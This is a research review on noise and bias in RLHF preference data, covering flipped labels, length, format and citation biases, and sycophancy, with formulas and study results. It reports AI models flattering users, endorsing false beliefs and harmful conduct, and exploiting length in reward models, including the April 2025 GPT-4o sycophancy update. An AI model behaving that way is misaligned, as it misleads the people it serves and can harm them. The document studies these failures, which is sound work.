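Raters sometimes pick the answer they consider worse, for example because they click the wrong button. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give a formula for the effect of such flips. If p is the true probability that a rater prefers A, and ε is the probability that an error reverses the label, then:

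observed preference for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Suppose 80% of raters really prefer the warning about ulcers, and errors reverse 20% of the labels. The warning then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the recorded choices. It still wins, as it would if errors reversed any share of the labels below half, but the developer needs more comparisons to be sure of the result. A majority of five raters picks the warning 94% of the time without errors, but only 81% with them.

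Errors that all go in the same direction are more serious than errors that go both ways. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the warning, but 40% of them choose the soothing answer when they are tired because it is quicker to read. If nobody makes the opposite mistake, the warning's share falls to 48%, and the soothing answer wins.

In a third experiment, Wu randomly flipped up to half of the training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models of different sizes on the results. The table shows the effects on the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters, alongside the formula's predictions for an 80% preference.

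| Labels reversed | A true 80% preference appears as | Accuracy lost on test pairs | Test pairs on which the model changed its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 62% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, shrank much faster than accuracy. The smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the margin of a larger model with 2 billion parameters halved at 33%. For comparison, if the art experts had a settled view on every pair, their repeat rates would imply errors on only about 3% to 12% of pairs.

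Wu regards the steady accuracy as a danger because developers who check only accuracy wouldn't notice the damage. But the formula predicts a smaller margin even when the ranking is intact. With 20% of labels reversed, the Bradley-Terry gap for an 80% preference falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Halving every gap doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks. In RLHF, it weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which a developer can offset by lowering β. The changed choices in the last column are more worrying, although some probably involve close pairs on which even a model trained on the original labels would be unreliable.

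Wu also used the damaged reward models for best-of-N, with up to 64 answers per prompt, and measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels. The gains shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The damaged models' own scores still rose with N, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. This would happen with any reward model, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score.

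It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, the margin nearly disappeared if they came from the closest pairs but stayed largely intact if they came from the clearest. Raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so spreading the flips evenly may understate the damage. Wu's test on the closest pairs may overstate it, because Wu reversed every label in that group, and raters who were guessing would get about half of them right.

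Trained policies may be more sensitive to flipped labels than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce a policy's win rate by 30%. Random error can therefore substantially weaken a policy even though it leaves the order of preferences intact.

### Order, fatigue and stress

Inconsistency becomes a systematic bias when something affects many raters in the same way, as the reactor wording did. The position of an answer on the screen could also do this. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. The experiment didn't test AI answers. Developers can largely prevent this bias by randomising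 which answer appears on which side, as Wu did. Position then favours each answer about equally often, so its effect is random error.

There is less evidence about fatigue. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, but they didn't measure this.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could also bias choices. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for example from distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no measurements of this effect and rely mainly on evidence from content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain. They acknowledge that direct evidence about raters who compare answers is limited.

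A small shift shared by some raters could survive averaging. The real figures are unknown, but suppose 20% of comparisons come from stressed raters, and stress makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting answer, however many raters there are, and the reward model scores that answer 0.12 higher. With a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

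Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group correlate at 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The most direct test needs records of what each rater has seen, which outsiders don't have.

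### Repeats, abstentions and weights

The simplest way to measure consistency is to ask some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch most people who answer at random but not to tell good raters apart. With 20 repeats, someone whose true consistency is 80% could easily score from 65% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues used repeats as one of their quality checks and excluded nobody.

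Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend letting raters say they are unsure. They cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the pattern of answers, but they didn't test the idea on preference data. Zhao and colleagues let their experts declare a tie. Some experts never did, while one did in 26% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the rest of their panel, perhaps because they declared ties even when the answers differed in quality. Raters may therefore need guidance on how close two answers have to be before they abstain.

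Developers can also keep all the labels and give the doubtful ones less weight. Xu and colleagues developed a version of DPO that estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. It bases the estimate on how long the two answers are, how predictable their wording is and how clearly the policy distinguishes between them. In ordinary DPO, a label has a weight of 0.9 if the policy gives the labelled choice a probability of 10%. With an estimated flip probability of 20%, the weight falls to 0.21. If the estimate is above 50%, training favours the rejected answer.

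Xu and colleagues prove that, with the right flip probabilities and unlimited data, this method would learn the same preferences as training on clean labels. In practice, it has to estimate those probabilities without knowing which labels are wrong. A surprising label may come from a careless rater or from the only rater who noticed that the person taking ibuprofen could have an ulcer.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability, infer the most likely correct label and give more weight to pairs on which raters agree. They report better results than widely used methods on alignment benchmarks. Weighting by agreement should reduce the effect of careless clicking, but it strengthens any mistake most raters share. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistently they answer repeated or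 reworded questions, but haven't tested this. A pharmacist who always picked the answer with a warning would then keep their full weight even if every other rater disagreed, but so would someone who always picked the shorter answer.

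## Length, format and confidence as distorting cues

An answer about ibuprofen that lists the warning signs of an ulcer is usually longer than one that only says to take it with food. People who want the warning signs will therefore often pick the longer answer, even if they don't care about length. Good answers are also more likely to have headings, a confident tone and citations, which are easier to notice than a false statement about bleeding.

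Length, format and confidence can distort the preference signal at two stages. Raters may use such a feature as a shortcut, for example by picking a long answer because it looks thorough. The reward model may also come to rely on the feature more than the raters did, even if they read everything carefully. Better instructions can reduce raters' shortcuts, but they won't fix a reward model that gives the feature too much weight after training on careful choices.

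### Shortcuts that raters take

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of online raters marked errors in the outputs, and other groups scored their quality and assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error.

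The raters reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, especially in assertive outputs. In cautious outputs, the researchers found fewer errors than usual, probably because these outputs were shorter and made fewer claims, but the raters reported more than usual. This is fairly strong evidence that the raters were mistaken, because they were judging facts that the researchers had checked separately. However, Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

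Asking raters about specific errors doesn't fully solve the problem. Raters marked an output as less factual when it appeared under the wrong question, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their detailed judgments. Overall quality scores were even less sensitive to factual errors, which lowered them much less than a refusal to answer did. Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores (0.68), but this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

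Citations can also impress people even when they are irrelevant. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing AI systems that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A coefficient of 0.29 means that an answer one normalised unit ahead has a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

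The voters apparently didn't distinguish between citations that supported a claim and those that didn't. It is less clear that adding an irrelevant citation wins votes, because the analysis is correlational. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were also loosely related to the claim, so voters may have found them useful.

Researchers judging answers in their own line of work behaved differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. But *OmniScientist* (2025) describes votes on a literature review in which the number of citations was almost decisive.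 The effect of citations seems to depend on who is judging and what they want from the answer.

Public voting sites may be open to many more shortcuts. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government site where anyone can compare two anonymous AI answers. By February 2026 it had collected over 250,000 votes, mostly on conversations in French. The team lists several possible biases:

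- Answer style: voters may favour longer, more confident or chattier answers, or ones with more emojis.
- Opening words: the beginning of an answer may influence voters more than the rest.
- Response speed: a faster answer may seem more fluent or reliable. The site shows both answers together once they are ready, but the team thinks differences in speed may still matter.
- Careless reading: some voters may not finish both answers and may go by length, tone or formatting instead.

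These are warnings based partly on earlier research. The team did not measure the effects on its own site, but it publishes the votes so that other researchers can.

### What the reward model adds

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer outputs. They trained a language model separately on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses votes from a technical question-and-answer site, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated labels. They sorted outputs into narrow bands of length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and compared reward model scores before and after training within each band.

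| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| How often the longer answer won in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward model score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The WebGPT column shows how a reward model can exaggerate a mild tendency. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.23. But if the reward model learns little else from the data, length will determine most of its rankings, however small the gap is. This reward model predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer. Training the policy exaggerates the tendency further, because with a KL weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer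 by about 10.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won about equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, which suggests that it had learned little apart from length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. The policy trained there wrote much shorter answers, and simulated judges preferred them to the usual ones 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between reward and length, so an excess of long winners can't be the only cause of that correlation.

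In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Language models made these judgments, and any bias they have towards long answers can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting policy won only 48% of the time, even though those outputs were longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

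*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models on pairs of answers with roughly the same content. The answers in each pair differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to contain more of it, then rewrote those versions to remove it, so that both answers in a pair carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

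People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. But people chose lists about as often as the reward models, which chose them 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, a rate the researchers call miscalibration.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace these tendencies to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. This could explain why the reward models favoured lists, but not why they favoured length, since the paper's counts imply that the longer answer won only about 46% of the time. The people in the experiment didn't favour longer versions either. The models may have done so because padded answers resembled detailed answers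 that had won for other reasons.

### When raters are right to prefer more

People may have good reason to prefer a longer answer, because the extra text may contain a useful warning. Clear formatting makes instructions easier to follow, so a preference for a list may be just the feedback a developer wants. Complicated language can also be a good sign, since Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in outputs that used it.

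Researchers can tell a useful preference from a mistake by holding the content constant. If people still choose a list when both versions say the same things, they prefer the format itself. By this test, the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment liked lists and disliked extra length. Their dislike of length suggests that people who choose longer answers elsewhere often do so for the content. But the rewriting may have added unusually obvious padding, and with only 100 pairs, the 33.7% figure could easily be off by nine points.

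Comparing responses with the same content can't show whether a preference leads people to accept false statements. That requires an independent check of correctness, like the one Hosking and colleagues made. But their experiment didn't keep the content the same, because the hidden instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they sounded.

The effect of length also depends on the purpose of the answer. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.33 across all questions but only 0.16 when people were looking up a fact, apparently because a short answer would do. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted. Three experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. When hired raters judge answers to other people's questions, a developer can at least tell them the purpose. For example, asking "Which answer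 would help this person decide whether to see a doctor?" gives raters a reason to value a warning and ignore padding.

None of these studies combines all three safeguards: comparing answers with the same content, checking each claim separately and telling raters what the answer is for.

### Adjusting rankings for length and style

A site that ranks AI models can estimate how much length contributes to votes and subtract it. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

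P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ(f_A − f_B))

Here f is a feature of each answer, such as its length, and γ is the advantage that one extra unit of the feature brings. A program estimates the scores and γ together from all the votes. The result is a length-controlled ranking if length is the only feature, and a style-controlled ranking if features such as headings and lists are added.

Suppose people compare models A and B on 200 questions. On 100 of them the two answers are equally long, and A wins 45. On the other 100, A's answer is one unit longer, and A wins 75. Overall A wins 60% of the time, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry model puts it 0.41 ahead. The adjusted model fits these equations:

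- Equal length: s_A − s_B = ln(45/55) = −0.20
- A longer: s_A − s_B + γ = ln(75/25) = 1.10

So γ is 1.30, and adjusting for length reverses the ranking, leaving A 0.20 behind. The adjustment also makes it harder to climb a public ranking just by writing more.

The calculation is only fair if the extra length didn't make A's answers better. If A wrote more on exactly the questions that needed a longer answer, the adjustment takes away credit that A deserved. The formula also assumes that length helps equally on every question, although *Search Arena*'s separate figure for factual questions suggests that it doesn't. And if A's answers were always one unit longer than B's, these votes couldn't separate A's quality from the effect of length. Doing so would require comparisons with other models.

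The estimated effect of length also depends on what else researchers control for. *SciArena* (2025), which describes the site where Hou and colleagues' 102 researchers voted, reports a length coefficient of 0.14 and presents this low figure as a sign that the data are reliable. When Hou and colleagues also controlled for citations, unique content and differences between models, length had no significant effect. Some of the apparent preference for length was probably a preference for other features of longer answers.

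### Training pairs that break the link

Adjusting a ranking doesn't change the reward model, so Bharadwaj and colleagues created extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as vagueness, and asked a language model to add it to the rejected answer. Each new pair kept the original preferred answer and set it against, for example, a vaguer version of the rejected one. Further training on these pairs trained the reward models not to score an answer higher for having the feature.

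Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

These increases show that the method assumes the targeted feature is undesirable. The feature always belongs to the losing answer in the new pairs, so the reward model learns to penalise it. That works for vagueness, which people seldom want, but people liked the lists, and the reward models already favoured them about as much as people did. A developer therefore needs human judgments of each feature before deciding whether to train against it. The experiment also didn't train a policy on the corrected scores, so it doesn't show whether doing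 so would produce better answers.

### A bias parameter for each rater

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, change the model of the rater instead. The developer names a feature, such as being long, and the method assumes that rater k adds a personal bonus θ_k to any answer that has it. This adds one term to the DPO loss:

loss = −average of ln σ(u + θ_k(δ_chosen − δ_rejected))

Here u is the quantity inside σ in ordinary DPO, and δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rater gives long answers a bonus of 1, and u is 0, so the policy has not yet learned to favour either answer. Ordinary DPO gives either choice a weight of 0.5. The new method gives the choice a weight of 0.27 if the rater picked the long answer and 0.73 if they picked the short one, because a choice made against the rater's bias is better evidence of quality.

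However, votes alone can't show how much bias all the raters share. Suppose one rater's votes imply a bonus of 1.5 for long answers and another's imply 0.5. Their biases are 1.5 and 0.5 if length is worthless, but 1 and 0 if length is really worth 0.5. Both explanations predict the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove in general that, as long as enough raters have judged the same pairs, the votes determine the differences between the raters' biases but not the average.

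The developer has to set the feature's average some other way. By default, the method is designed to keep the feature about as common as in the starting policy, which also preserves any bias that policy had. The developer can instead set a target, such as using two groups of names equally often.

When simulated raters favoured answers signed with women's names, ordinary DPO raised a small language model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%. With the correction, it was about 55%. Ferrara and colleagues then used 30,847 judgments by 227 real raters. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from an average of 289 tokens to 385, and the correction removed about half of the increase. Nobody knows whether half was the right amount, because some of the longer answers may have been better.

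A single bias parameter for everyone worked about as well as one for each rater, because the policy has no information about who will judge its answer. A single parameter would suit a site like compar:IA, which doesn't require accounts and so can't follow individual voters over time. Separate parameters are more useful for identifying biased raters. In the simulation, their estimates correlated with the raters' true biases at 0.95 or higher.

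The method corrects only the features that the developer names, as do older methods designed for length. Correcting one feature can also make another worse. One of the older methods, at its recommended strength, shortened answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with special formatting to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by raters known to be unbiased. But the developer would need evidence other than votes to identify those raters, such as a separate check of whether the answers they prefer are correct.

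## Preference for agreement and flattery

A developer can measure an answer's length without reading the question, but has to know whether the user was right to judge whether the answer should have agreed. Suppose someone writes that ibuprofen can't cause ulcers because shops sell it without a prescription. An answer that agrees is wrong and possibly dangerous, though agreeing would have been correct if the person had written that ibuprofen can cause ulcers.

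Sycophancy means endorsing a user's conduct or views, whether stated or implied, when doing so is inaccurate or shows poor judgment. A sycophantic answer may accept a false claim, praise a weak poem because the user wrote it, or assure someone who treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the features that predict raters' choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. They then fitted this model:

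P(A over B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not trained on, close to the 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. However, GPT-4 judged truthfulness in this analysis, and users are often right. If GPT-4 missed some errors, part of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for accuracy.

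Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to classify whether each user's claim was valid and rate each answer on a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched human judgments on about 92% of test items. They applied the model to HH-RLHF, to votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

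| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The gap is the first row minus the third for one kind of claim. When the two answers differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when the user's factual claim was valid than when their moral claim was invalid, which is roughly what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters favoured agreement most when it was least appropriate.

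These results make it hard to argue that raters simply prefer flattery. But even when raters choose well, a reward model might learn to favor agreement regardless of whether the person is right. That may be the easiest pattern to learn if raters mostly reward agreement with people who are right.

Sharma and colleagues also tested persuasive answers that agreed with a false claim, using prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

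These percentages describe a reward model that Anthropic trained on both human and AI judgments. Crowdworkers choosing between the sycophantic answers and the explained corrections generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from not knowing the facts than from enjoying agreement.

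### How people respond to being affirmed

People asking about their own behaviour have more reason to enjoy agreement than hired raters do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

The 49% is a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the human rate was 0% and the models averaged 51%. According to Stanford (2026), the 49% combines these two sets of prompts. It can't be a relative increase, because a relative increase from zero is undefined.

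The size of the difference depends partly on how the researchers counted. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, although they report that the finding holds with other baselines, such as judgments by crowdworkers. For general advice, they counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, and the typical model gave such an answer to 885 of the 3,027 questions. They counted the same way for a third set, which contained 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a signature. The models endorsed the behaviour in 47% of the answers that took a clear side, or roughly one in ten of all the statements.

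Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after affirming replies than after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

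| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after affirming ones. The affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

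The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the affirming replies and how much from the critical ones. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also scored a single response instead of choosing between two. Even so, a developer who trained on these scores would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

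In the second experiment, participants gave lower ratings to replies they were told came from an AI system, but those replies influenced their judgments just as much.

### From a mild preference to frequent agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on such choices makes a policy more sycophantic. Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the KL weight β used here. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. With the KL weight, their result becomes:

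increase in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers and is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/β). Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the same answers. The result follows because the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β)/Z, so the new rate of agreement is the starting policy's average of A · e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance divided by Z.

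When β is large, optimisation is weak and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The increase is then about Cov(A, r)/β, which is positive whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

To trace the score gap back to raters, Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer, the mixed-pair bias statistic is:

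B = average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, B equals the average gap between the scores of agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer about ibuprofen 60% of the time. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.41. Suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same score, as do all corrections, and that the starting policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. Its odds of agreeing are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.41/β):

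- With β = 1, the odds become 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the policy agrees 27% of the time.
- With β = 0.2, they become 0.25 × 1.5⁵ = 1.90, so it agrees 65% of the time.

The raters' preference is the same in both cases and close to the 59% in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, although that figure includes agreement with valid claims. Stronger optimisation turns this mild preference into a policy that usually confirms the user's mistake.

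Best-of-N has an even larger effect in this example, because it uses only the order of the scores. The highest-scoring answer agrees with the user unless all N answers are corrections. The agreement rate is therefore 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16. These rates would be the same if raters had preferred agreement only 51% of the time.

A policy that rarely agrees with the false belief before preference training is less likely to agree with it afterward. If it agrees 1% of the time at first, training with β = 0.2 raises the rate only to 7%. Strong factual accuracy before preference training therefore gives a policy some protection.

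B can also be negative when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose one correction in ten is so clear that it beats any agreeing answer 99% of the time, while agreeing answers beat the other corrections 60% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Training will favour correction because the clear corrections score so much higher than the other answers.

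### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistake added. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then compared the average scores of the two sets. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

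The reward models therefore gave correction the higher score on most prompts, so training on them could reduce sycophancy overall while increasing it on a large minority of questions. The test can't show how much of the problem came from raters, since the reward models may have scored agreement too highly for other reasons.

Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects using Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 answers per prompt, made the system less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Reinforcement learning made it repeat mistakes about a poem's author more often, and made its feedback on an argument depend more on whether the user liked the argument. The system was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

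Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced sycophancy through the training of three families of open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) by testing versions from each stage. The table averages their results over the three families.

| | Before instruction training | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
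| Matching the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The larger increases in the second and third rows came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. This is strong evidence that preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy, or even the main one in these models.

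The results don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' formula, which predicts that preference training will have little effect when the reward doesn't favour agreement. They may not apply to companies that use different preference data or optimise harder. Human preferences may still be partly responsible for sycophancy, because the people who write or select example answers may favour agreeable ones too. The test of opinions also counts any agreement as sycophancy, even if the user's view is reasonable.

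### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is:

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the ibuprofen example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.41/β), so λ is 0.41 for any β. Subtracting 0.41 from the rewards of agreeing answers removes their advantage, so the policy agrees 20% of the time, as it did at the start.

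Of the policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the policy learned from the reward model. But the penalty only prevents training from adding sycophancy, and reducing the rate below 20% would take a larger one.

Detecting agreement is the hard part. Someone who asks "When should I take ibuprofen, since it can't hurt my stomach?" hasn't asked whether the belief is true. An answer that only suggests a time of day might count as neutral, but it doesn't correct the mistake and may seem to confirm it. A detector also must not flag polite corrections, such as one that begins by calling the user's assumption understandable.

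Training can shift the policy toward any agreement the detector misses. Suppose half of the starting policy's agreeing answers agree openly, half only imply agreement, and the detector catches only the open ones. With β = 0.2 and the penalty of 0.41, the trained policy openly agrees 6% of the time and implies agreement 46% of the time. The total is 52%, not much below the 65% it would reach without the penalty.

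The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would train the policy to contradict people who are right. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction, adding a user request for truthful answers to each dialogue before Claude 2's reward model scored it. Best-of-N then selected less sycophantic answers than it did with the ordinary reward model, but there was still a lot of room for improvement. In another test, a system instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers about each of the hardest misconceptions. The ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of these misconceptions. A perfect judge would have picked one for about 25%,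 because some sets contained no truthful answer.

Developers can also change who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions, because they share the mistake in the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results for Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts, fit this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the results to confirm it. Independent raters may favor agreement less, but they know less about what the user wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the balance of valid and invalid claims in the data before training.

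### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, after giving users' approval more influence over its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, and the rollback took about 24 hours according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

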